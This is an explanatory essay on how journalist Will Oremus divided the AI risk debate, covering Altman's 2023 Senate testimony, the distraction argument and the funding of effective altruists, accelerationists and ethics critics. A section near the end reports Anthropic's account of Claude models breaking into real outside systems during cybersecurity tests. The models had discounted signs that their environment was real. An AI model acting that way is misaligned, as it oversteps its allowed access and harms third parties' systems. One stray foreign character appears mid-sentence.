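# Will Oremus on AI Doomers, Accelerationists and Effective Altruism

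## Who Will Oremus is and how he divides the AI debate

Will Oremus is an American journalist who covers technology for The Atlantic. The magazine hired him from The Washington Post in March 2026, and before the Post he worked at the online publications OneZero and Slate, according to *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech* (Roush, 2026). AI is one part of his beat. Roush mentions his reporting on the AI industry's effort to scan millions of the world's books, a profile of a policeman who spent a month in jail over a Charlie Kirk meme, and work on the conspiracy theories that followed a hurricane in North Carolina. In a May 2023 interview with the public radio program On the Media, while he was at the Post, Oremus explained how he divided the argument over AI's dangers.

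That argument had only recently reached the general public. For years, some researchers had debated whether advanced AI posed an existential risk, meaning it might kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Others had studied bias and error in software already in use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, turned both subjects into news. Journalists have mostly explained the debate by sorting people into camps. The four relevant here are AI safety advocates, effective altruists, effective accelerationists, and critics who work on AI ethics. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. The label, often used with hostility, can apply to people in more than one camp.

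### The four camps

AI safety advocates worry that AI systems could become too capable for humans to control. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published at the end of May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had kept it short because a long list of remedies would dilute the message. Columbia Journalism Review noted that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

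People who take AI risk seriously still don't agree with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the field, wants all frontier development shut down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that builds frontier AI, also takes the risks seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The headline called his resignation a "doomer moment," though a person can consider AI development a reckless gamble without believing that disaster is certain. Matthew Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, pointed out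 that nobody calls people who want to regulate power companies "electricity doomers." He wrote that, outside a handful of internet personalities, few of those who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also separates AI safety from AI doom.

Effective altruism is both a philosophy and a network of people who take it seriously. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines it as a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world, which is close to how members describe it. Michel Justen, who discloses that he works at a journalism center supported by the movement's main funder, traces its connection to AI in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Effective altruists began by looking for the most useful donations to people in extreme poverty, and that is still a core part of what they do. Over time, leading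 members came to give more moral weight to people who have not been born yet, a view they call longtermism. Extinction would erase all of those future lives, so preventing it became a higher priority, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The shift was slow. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's main funder, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and became convinced of the danger only in the years after.

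Effective accelerationists, who shorten their name to e/acc in a play on effective altruism, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. The movement formed on Twitter in late 2022 around an anonymous account called BasedBeffJezos, whose founding statement proposed following the "will of the universe," meaning a tendency in thermodynamics toward larger and smarter civilizations that capture more and more energy. In this view, AI is the next step, and intelligence will eventually have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Investors such as Marc Andreessen spread a milder version with more practical concerns: governments might use AI rules to gain Orwellian powers, big companies might use talk of safety to shut out small ones, and people will die during delays whom better technology would have saved. Accelerationists dismiss arguments that AI could kill everyone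 as unscientific and overly pessimistic, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

The AI ethics camp grew out of academic and corporate research on fairness in the mid-2010s. Justen dates much of its energy to work in 2016 that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing. Its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020, and Margaret Mitchell, who worked with Gebru on "model cards," a now common way of documenting AI systems. People in this camp attribute harm to institutions and the people who run them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology gives more reason to fear whoever controls a tool than the tool itself. Justen thinks the camp has since merged into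 a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that complains about energy, water and copyright as well as bias.

These camps overlap, especially safety and effective altruism. In November 2023, The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described many "doomers" as influenced by effective altruism. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, brought their own authority to the safety cause after ChatGPT, and the coalition now includes people whose main worry is jobs, child safety or concentrated power. Some of the sharpest attacks on effective altruism come from people who want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that "humanists" should take over the lead because effective altruists are entangled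 with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Anthropic is a common point of disagreement. Yudkowsky's circle tends to consider it hypocritical, while people near effective altruism's main funder tend to consider it a cautious company that has to be at the frontier to do the research and set the standards.

Effective altruists and accelerationists take opposite positions on how fast to develop AI, but both movements have roots in the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. Yudkowsky was a prominent voice there as a teenager, and around 1998 he declared that reaching the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours, "as fast as possible" was "the Interim Meaning of Life." He has since completely reversed his position. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White says she thinks the two groups still resemble each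 other because effective altruists, though they often want a slower timeline, still want someone to build the AI.

### Too smart or too dumb

In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, host Brooke Gladstone asked Oremus which ideas had come up at that week's Senate hearing on AI. He said there were broadly "two ways of thinking about the threats." The first, sometimes called "AI safety," concerns what happens if AI gets too smart, and how to make sure it doesn't go rogue and kill us all. He described this subject as speculative and far-off. The second, sometimes called "AI ethics," concerns how humans could misuse AI tools and how the tools could deceive people. As his own examples of the ethics concerns, he said that companies might hand decisions to an AI that makes bad ones at a huge scale, and nobody would know why, because nobody knows exactly how the system works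 or what data went into it. He also said that a great many people might lose their jobs before their employers noticed that the replacements had "really insidious biases" built in.

In Oremus's summary, people in the safety framework fear that AI will get too smart, while those in the ethics framework fear that today's AI is "too dumb, for lack of a better word," and that users will overestimate its intelligence and give it work it isn't suited for.

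When Gladstone asked for an example, Oremus chose medicine. Doctors already laugh ruefully about "Dr. Google," the patient's habit of looking up symptoms online. Oremus granted that search results are not always reliable, but he pointed out that patients can see whose site they are on, choose the sites they know are better, and read those with some skepticism. Google and Microsoft were then building chatbots into their search engines, and a chatbot's answer doesn't identify a publisher. The patient can't find out whether the model learned from WebMD, a well-known health site, or from "some conspiracy quack's blog."

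The example is a good one, but it shows something slightly different from what he used it to show. The chatbot need not be dumb. Its answer may be correct, and even better than what the patient would have found alone, but the patient can no longer judge how far to trust it. A more capable model trained on equally secret data would not fix this. Publishing the training data would help researchers look for bad sources, but it would not tell a patient which sources lay behind a particular sentence, because a language model blends what it learns from a very large number of texts. So the problem is partly the model's opacity, and "too dumb" describes only its lack of competence.

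The phrase "too dumb" fits some of his other cases even less well. Oremus listed misuse and deception first under AI ethics, but a swindler who clones a voice does more harm when the software works better. Job losses fit only partly. He imagined employers who replace people and then discover that it was "all a big mistake," which is a case of AI being too dumb, but workers can also lose their jobs to a machine that does the work well, and his contrast has no obvious place for them. However, he used the phrase in a short radio conversation and apologized for the wording, so it would be unfair to hold him to it as a definition.

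He also divided ways of thinking, whereas most guides to the subject divide people. Under his scheme, one person can worry about both a rogue superintelligence and a biased hiring tool. But because the scheme sorts worries, it leaves out the accelerationists, who expect AI to become enormously capable and welcome it. Effective altruists fit only partly. Their work on AI belongs under "safety," but Oremus's description mentions neither their reason for doing it, which is the moral weight of future people, nor their work on poverty.

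Oremus named neither e/acc nor effective altruism in the interview. He probably left out e/acc because the movement was only a few months old; Justen puts its peak in 2024. Effective altruists, however, had been working on AI risk for years. Longer lists of factions were also available. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several competing groups at the end of March, and in April the Post itself ran a guide to them, which ITPro Today republished as *Doomsday to Utopia*. The guide described one sect that was certain AI could kill us all and another that was convinced it would help humanity flourish. According to the guide, insiders sometimes disagreed on basic definitions, including that of "AI safety," which had once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Roush's examples of Oremus's later reporting do not concern effective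 altruism or accelerationism, and the two-part division is best read as Oremus's view in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out.

### How well the division holds

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the labels "ethics" and "safety." They think "ethics" misleads because effective altruism and longtermism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, and how much we owe to people in the distant future is an ethical question. They think "safety" misleads because, if it covers only extinction, it leaves out the harm a biased police algorithm does to the people it wrongs. They also object to sorting the two by date. Bias will be with us for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" describes it poorly, and AI that humans fail to control could do significant harm within a decade. Oremus makes the assumption they warn against when he writes "far-off."

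Bristow and colleagues find two stereotypes behind the labels, which they call Ethics and Alignment, with capital letters. The stereotypical Ethics researcher traces AI's harms to social causes, dismisses recent progress as hype, holds developers responsible for what they build, and is dismissive of effective altruism. The stereotypical Alignment researcher sees a technical problem, believes the hype, thinks competition and geopolitics have taken some choices away from developers, and entered the field through effective altruism. Many real people hold some views from each list, and in the conference version of the paper, Bristow and colleagues call the groups "two overlapping communities." They also find that both groups think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, governments need strong rules, and design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later.

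Their paper nonetheless supports Oremus's division more than its title suggests. Setting stereotypes aside, they treat disagreement about the likelihood of out-of-control AI as a root of the other differences. The Alignment community generally expects that, if progress continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that humans cannot control, while the Ethics community gives this a negligible chance in the foreseeable future, or none. The two communities' quarrels about urgency, money and who is arguing in good faith follow from this disagreement. It is more or less Oremus's "too smart" question, so he had identified a real division but given its sides misleading names.

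Oremus missed a difference in values. According to Bristow and colleagues, Alignment research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics research puts first the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people who agree about how capable AI is could still disagree about these priorities. Bristow and colleagues quote the linguist Emily Bender's explanation that elites dwell on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else" does first.

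Bristow and colleagues worked from published arguments and did not survey anyone, so they cannot say how common mixed views are. Most researchers may fit one stereotype fairly closely, while the exceptions write more. Their claim that there are more than two camps is easier to support because it needs only examples. They list many, including e/acc, security professionals, open-source developers, venture investors and people outside the rich countries.

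Other writers have divided the debate differently. In November 2023, during the fight over OpenAI's leadership, The Economist contrasted "doomers" with "boomers," who play down the risk of apocalypse and stress how much AI could speed up progress. This division is about how fast to develop AI, so it includes the accelerationists but leaves out the ethics critics. A column in Prospect objects that someone can worry that a system might decide criminal cases or welfare claims on biased information without being a doomer or an accelerationist. Oremus's division does cover the ethics critics, but because it is about what could go wrong with AI, it omits the accelerationists.

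Yglesias draws a different line, between people who expect superintelligence and people who don't. He calls the doubters "normalizers" and includes both critics of algorithmic bias and startup investors hoping to get rich, because both view AI as they would any other tech industry product.

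## His judgment of the warnings about existential risk

Oremus gave his fullest known judgment of the extinction warnings in response to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI on May 16, 2023, where Altman testified to Congress for the first time. He objected to what happens when lawmakers and the press hear such warnings from the head of the leading AI company, but he did not argue that the warnings were false.

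### The hearing

Technology executives usually have a bad time in Congress. Oremus told On the Media that Altman's hearing was more like the low-key sessions in which independent experts educate lawmakers, except that Altman was building the technology. *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*, which Oremus had written with Zakrzewski and Lima for the Post, described a "relatively warm reception" and the preparation behind it. Altman had spent weeks meeting policymakers in private. The night before the hearing, he had dinner with about 60 members of Congress and had ChatGPT write a speech for one of them, introducing a pretend bill to name a post office after another. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs."

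Gladstone thought the strangest moment came from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency to license powerful models, safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Oremus wondered whether it still counted as regulatory capture, an industry's control of its own regulator, if lawmakers "just hand you the keys."

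The joke is fair to Kennedy but not to some others in the room. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the whole session, in which two people raised the same worry. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, warned that heavy rules could shut out small companies and otherwise change nothing. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) pointed out that the United States still had no national AI agency.

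Oremus also objected to the choice of witnesses. A few years earlier, members of Google's ethical AI team had co-written a paper about the energy that ever-larger language models would need and the biases in their training data, and Google would not let them publish it. He didn't name the researchers, but his description fits the team that Gebru and Mitchell led. The subcommittee did not invite them, and Oremus said that lawmakers heard from "the industry folks" instead. Two of the three witnesses fit that description: Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Marcus had founded AI companies too, but he was the industry's harshest critic among the witnesses and told the senators they faced a "perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility." The senators did hear about bias and secret training data, but not from people who had given such a warning inside an AI company and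 could describe how the company reacted.

### The distraction argument

Oremus wrongly said that the hearing "really focused more on the speculative harms" than on present ones. The senators asked about election falsehoods, jobs, song rights, local newspapers, personal data, children, and how well the models work in languages other than English. Marcus raised bad medical advice, which was Oremus's own example. Near the end, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought was appropriate. Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks."

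Even the hearing's best opening for a discussion of extinction didn't produce one. Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman答 talked about jobs in reply. After Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," but he did not say how. The Post put those words in the headline of its story. The imbalance Oremus described existed more in the coverage than in the hearing, and his remarks about headlines and the "press cycle" fit the coverage much better.

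His general claim was that "the more you focus on how smart AI could be someday," the less you notice where it falls short now. He thought this mattered because companies in almost every industry were looking for ways to use AI, partly to impress investors and partly to save on staff. BuzzFeed and CNET had both told him that their investments in AI had nothing to do with their layoffs. He didn't believe them, and told listeners to "connect the dots." The fact that both companies invested in AI and laid off staff is weak evidence of a link, because Oremus himself mentioned that companies were going through a difficult financial period, which could explain the layoffs. But his practical point doesn't depend on that link. An editor who is thinking of replacing a reporter with a chatbot needs to know how often the chatbot makes things up, and she won't learn that from an argument about superintelligence.

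Many people made the distraction argument that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public discussion of risk, examines an editorial in which the journal Nature urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday." A week after the editorial, the Post ran an article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical." Neither piece settled whether worrying about existential risk displaces concern about AI's present harms.

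In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what the stories were about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though only the June experiment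 asked about all three.

Reading catastrophe stories mostly did not lower people's ratings of AI's immediate harms, as it should have if the stories distract people from those harms. As expected, the stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. In February they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of what distraction would do. The rise in the June experiment was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

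One result did favor Oremus. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people, they found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. June participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

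This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about the people Oremus had in mind. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a senator with seven minutes for questions has to choose between them. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was careful to say, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true." The experiments can't support a claim that strong, because they included no lawmakers, editors or funders. The May 2023 hearing is more useful evidence about lawmakers, and extinction took up very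 little of it.

Extinction warnings may fail to hold the public's attention rather than divert it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this.

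### The hero narrative

Oremus agreed with Gladstone that the hearing was one of the best marketing campaigns AI had ever had. He saw "a hero pose" in a chief executive about whom the press reports that his technology could destroy the world and that he has come to help prevent it. Oremus advised listeners to be wary of the idea that the man building the leading systems is "also the guy to save us from them."

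The hearing is good evidence that the pose worked. Senator Cory Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and praised his values. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, said that Altman's fears were sincere and that this was more apparent in person than on television. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Two years later, Marcus wrote that he had believed Altman and probably shouldn't have. He complained that Altman hadn't mentioned his indirect stake in the company through the startup investor Y Combinator or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

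None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, since a warning can be good for business and also true. Oremus never accused Altman of lying, and his advice applies equally if Altman was sincere.

Two writers took up the same problem in September 2026, after a safety researcher's public resignation from Anthropic set off a new round of warnings. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had just called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) sets aside what the executives believe and calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also suspects that the people who profit from the AI boom will profit from spending on AI safety.

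Lennard's argument from timing is weak. When opposition to an industry has been building for a while, almost any week will look convenient for a distraction. She also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest warnings, which counts against the theory that executives issue them to attract investment. And if companies did slow down, they would presumably build fewer data centers, so in this case people worried about extinction and local opponents of data centers want much the same thing. Her better point is that we can ask who gains from the conversation the executives have started without knowing what they privately think.

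In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that the people warning about existential risk believe their warnings and that "this isn't just marketing hype," though the warnings do produce hype as a byproduct. But he sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. He writes that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning more clearly. In his account, its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He compares their place in Silicon Valley to that of Scientology in Hollywood.

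Karpf's view that the people giving the warnings are sincere is more plausible than the theory that the warnings are all a sales pitch, since a person who gives up a well-paid job to warn people has probably convinced himself. His reason for dismissing the warnings is much weaker. A close-knit community can explain why its members agree, but they may still be right. Hinton and Bengio also developed similar fears after long careers in mainstream research. Karpf adds that Rationalists don't want governments to regulate the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the shutdown that Yudkowsky, the best-known Rationalist, wants.

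Karpf's convincing points are close to Oremus's. He expects each company to drop its promises as soon as they become inconvenient, because each wants to win. Someone who thinks the danger is real has even more reason than a skeptic to worry about that. Karpf also points out, as Oremus did not in 2023, that distrust of the companies is only useful if someone else can do the job. He has no confidence in the Trump administration as a regulator, and puts his hopes in local fights over data centers and in a collapse of the investment bubble.

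### The rules Altman wanted

Oremus's most concrete charge was that Altman said "regulate me" while avoiding the rules that would have caused trouble for OpenAI's business, such as those on training data, copyright and liability.

Oremus was right about training data. Marcus repeatedly asked for companies to disclose what their models learn from, so that researchers could look for bias. Altman endorsed published test results and outside audits, but not this disclosure. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to commit to not training models on musicians' work without their consent. Altman said that creators deserve control over how others use their work and that Jukebox, the OpenAI music system she was asking about, was only a research release, but he never made the commitment. Oremus added that the companies had already trained on copyrighted work and that there was "no unbaking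 that bread."

Oremus overstated his case on liability. He told Gladstone that Altman did not think AI companies should be liable when a model misleads someone. At the hearing, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether people harmed by AI could sue the company that made it, and Altman said companies should have "clear responsibility". He did not claim the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. When Hawley proposed a new right to sue, Altman seemed to think people could sue already, and said clearer laws would be good. He was vague and wanted users to share the responsibility, but he did not ask for immunity.

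The best evidence for Oremus's charge is an exchange he didn't mention. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked Altman what kind of licensing scheme he had in mind, he said it was meant for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do at the time. He said such AI might take a long time to arrive. So the strictest rule he offered would have applied to products OpenAI did not yet have, while rules on training data and copyright would have applied to ChatGPT immediately. He did support some rules for the present, such as labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training, but those would have been a small burden on OpenAI. Marcus later wrote that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation.

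By 2025 Altman had stopped asking for the license. He testified again on May 8, to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing about beating China in AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that his position had changed. He and three other executives wanted a hands-off approach, and Altman said that requiring vetting before release would be "disastrous." Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four whether they needed the federal standards institute, NIST, to help develop standards. The other three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). He had already told senators in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China get ahead, but he was then describing one risk of a policy he favored. By 2025 it had become his main argument against the policy.

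The 2025 hearing also weakens Oremus's explanation of why senators were so kind to Altman. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they were again "largely friendly and deferential", though he had come to talk about a race rather than disaster. Perhaps presenting himself as the man who might win that race for America worked just as well as presenting himself as the man who would save the world from AI.

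Altman's position moved again in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, had at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and released them to the public after officials approved. In September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the government's voluntary review of the company's next model, Astra, a "productive process." A company can refuse a voluntary review, so he could praise this one and still oppose a legal requirement. The technology had also changed, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its own "critical" level for cyberattack skills. Marcus explains the shift less generously, saying that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room." Either way, Oremus was right to tell people in 2023 not to treat Altman's offer to be regulated as a promise.

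### What the 2026 intrusions change

Oremus conceded in the interview that it would be foolish, only six months after ChatGPT came out, to claim that a very smart AI could never do serious harm. But he described the fear that AI might "go rogue" as speculative and far-off, which was a reasonable summary of the evidence at the time.

A little over three years after Oremus called the prospect far-off, AI has done damage by going beyond what its makers intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behavior misaligned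 but found no attempt at concealment.

That is still a long way from extinction. The models were doing tasks people had given them, and a human mistake had let them out. The incidents also don't fit neatly into Oremus's contrast between AI that is too smart and AI that is too dumb, because the models were skilled enough to break into real systems but showed poor judgment in not realizing the systems were real. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the labs' recklessness in pursuing something he doesn't think they can build, and one could read the intrusions that way. But a more capable model with the same poor judgment could do more damage, and the incidents can't show whether judgment will improve as fast as skill.

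Anthropic was reporting on its own models. The report was unflattering, which is some reason to trust it, but outsiders still depend on the company for much of what they know about how the models behaved. Oremus's advice about builders who offer to protect the public applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. No later article has surfaced in which he revises his 2023 judgment or applies it to these incidents.

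## The money and influence behind each camp

Oremus is not known to have published anything about who funds effective altruists, accelerationists or AI ethics critics, so the views in this section come from other writers. They have debated the funding at length because people in each camp accuse their opponents of arguing for whoever pays them.

### Effective altruism's donors

A few donors provide much of the money for work on AI's existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI, names four: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her estimate that the four have together given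 more than $1 billion. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

The money supports very different kinds of work. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Some campaign for a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy has funded technical research on making AI systems safe. So the $1 billion is a poor measure of spending to persuade the public.

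Some of the donors also have a stake in the industry. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors in Anthropic. The movement also has personal ties to the company's founders. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts that Karnofsky, then an executive at Open Philanthropy, was married to one of them. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its sale of shares to the public will bring the movement billions of dollars. That is plausible, since Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. But a pledge to donate doesn't determine who gets the money, and some of it may go to causes unrelated to AI.

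If Torres is right about the billions, effective altruists have a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well. That incentive would likely make them too gentle with the company, which is close to Williams's complaint that they can't be trusted to stop the industry. It fits less well with the accusation, common on the right, that their money is meant to turn people against AI.

The movement has also had influence in Washington. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report from Joe Biden's presidency, described a "small army" of effective altruists dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Some observers told Politico that the movement had become a cult obsessed with doomsday.

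### The OpenAI board

Effective altruist money led to a position of power most clearly at OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy gave it at least $30 million in its early years. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. He resigned to avoid a conflict of interest after a group of OpenAI researchers left in 2021 to start Anthropic, and his seat went to Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was also on the board of an effective altruist charity in Britain.

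On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman. It said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (Fortune, 2023). Accelerationists decided almost at once that ideology was the real reason. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day (Fortune, 2023). Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup," the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is accelerationist slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Roberts (2023) quoted him and predicted that the affair would make effective altruism even less popular. An OpenAI spokesman denied that any of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast rejected this, saying all the remaining directors had links to the movement.

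The denial was hard to believe in the cases of Toner and McCauley. But their connections to effective altruism explain how they got on the board better than how they voted. A source told The Independent that the directors feared Altman was making it impossible for them to supervise the company, and a director with no view on extinction could object to that. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also voted to remove him. Effective altruists may have cared more about supervision because they thought the technology was dangerous, so both explanations can be partly right.

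Altman returned within days, after about 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought him back. A source told The Free Press that almost all of them were of the e/acc mindset. That may be true, but employees with a financial interest in a company worth some $80 billion had a simpler reason to want its chief executive back. The movement's early grants had bought enough influence to choose some of the directors, but far too little to outweigh the staff and investors when large sums were at stake.

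### Accelerationist investors and Sacks's charge

The accelerationists' money comes mostly from technology investors. Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, when his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, managed $35 billion, according to The Ankler. The manifesto named BasedBeffJezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* points out that the manifesto's ideas were already popular among tech executives. The $35 billion isn't comparable to the $1 billion that Weiss-Blatt counted, because a venture firm manages its investors' money and can't spend it freely on politics. But the firm does fund some of the political groups that oppose AI regulation.

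By late 2025 the accelerationists had the better access to government. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, an openly hostile commentary, described Washington's AI policy as "in the hands of accelerationists." President Trump had dropped his predecessor's few federal rules on AI and was considering an order, which his Silicon Valley backers wanted, to punish states that wrote their own. But the accelerationists' influence has had limits. In 2026 the administration pressed OpenAI to hold back a model until officials approved it, which accelerationists were unlikely to have wanted, and the 404 Media headline reflects the disappointment.

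In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation about funding. Citing Weiss-Blatt's research, he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. As evidence that the "propaganda money" had worked, he pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

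The poll is weak evidence that Moskovitz's influence explains the gap in attitudes between China and the United States. The two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent experience of economic growth, and any of these could produce the gap. People's fears also don't match what the donors paid for. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment supported the same conclusion.

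Weiss-Blatt makes a better point when she says that this ecosystem is "top down" rather than a grassroots movement. Hundreds of organizations can look like hundreds of independent judgments when many depend on the same few donors. Adelstein replied that the groups are more fragmented than she suggests. Both can be right, since groups that never speak to each other may still apply to the same foundation. Open Philanthropy responded that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wants the technology's benefits too. Sacks's venture firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

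### The AI ethics critics

People who criticize AI for bias and misuse have much less money behind them, though they have some patrons. When Gebru started her own research institute in 2021, large American foundations including Ford and MacArthur backed it. Many others in the camp have university salaries. The Senate's choice of witnesses in May 2023 suggests that these critics have also had less access to lawmakers.

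Some critics depend on their readers for income. Torres, who with Gebru coined "TESCREAL," an acronym for a set of Silicon Valley philosophies that includes effective altruism, asked in September 2026 for 97 more paid subscribers to cover the year's bills. Subscriptions create their own motive, though not a corporate one, because people who pay for a newsletter that calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" probably don't want to read that it has some good points.

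### The fight of September 2026

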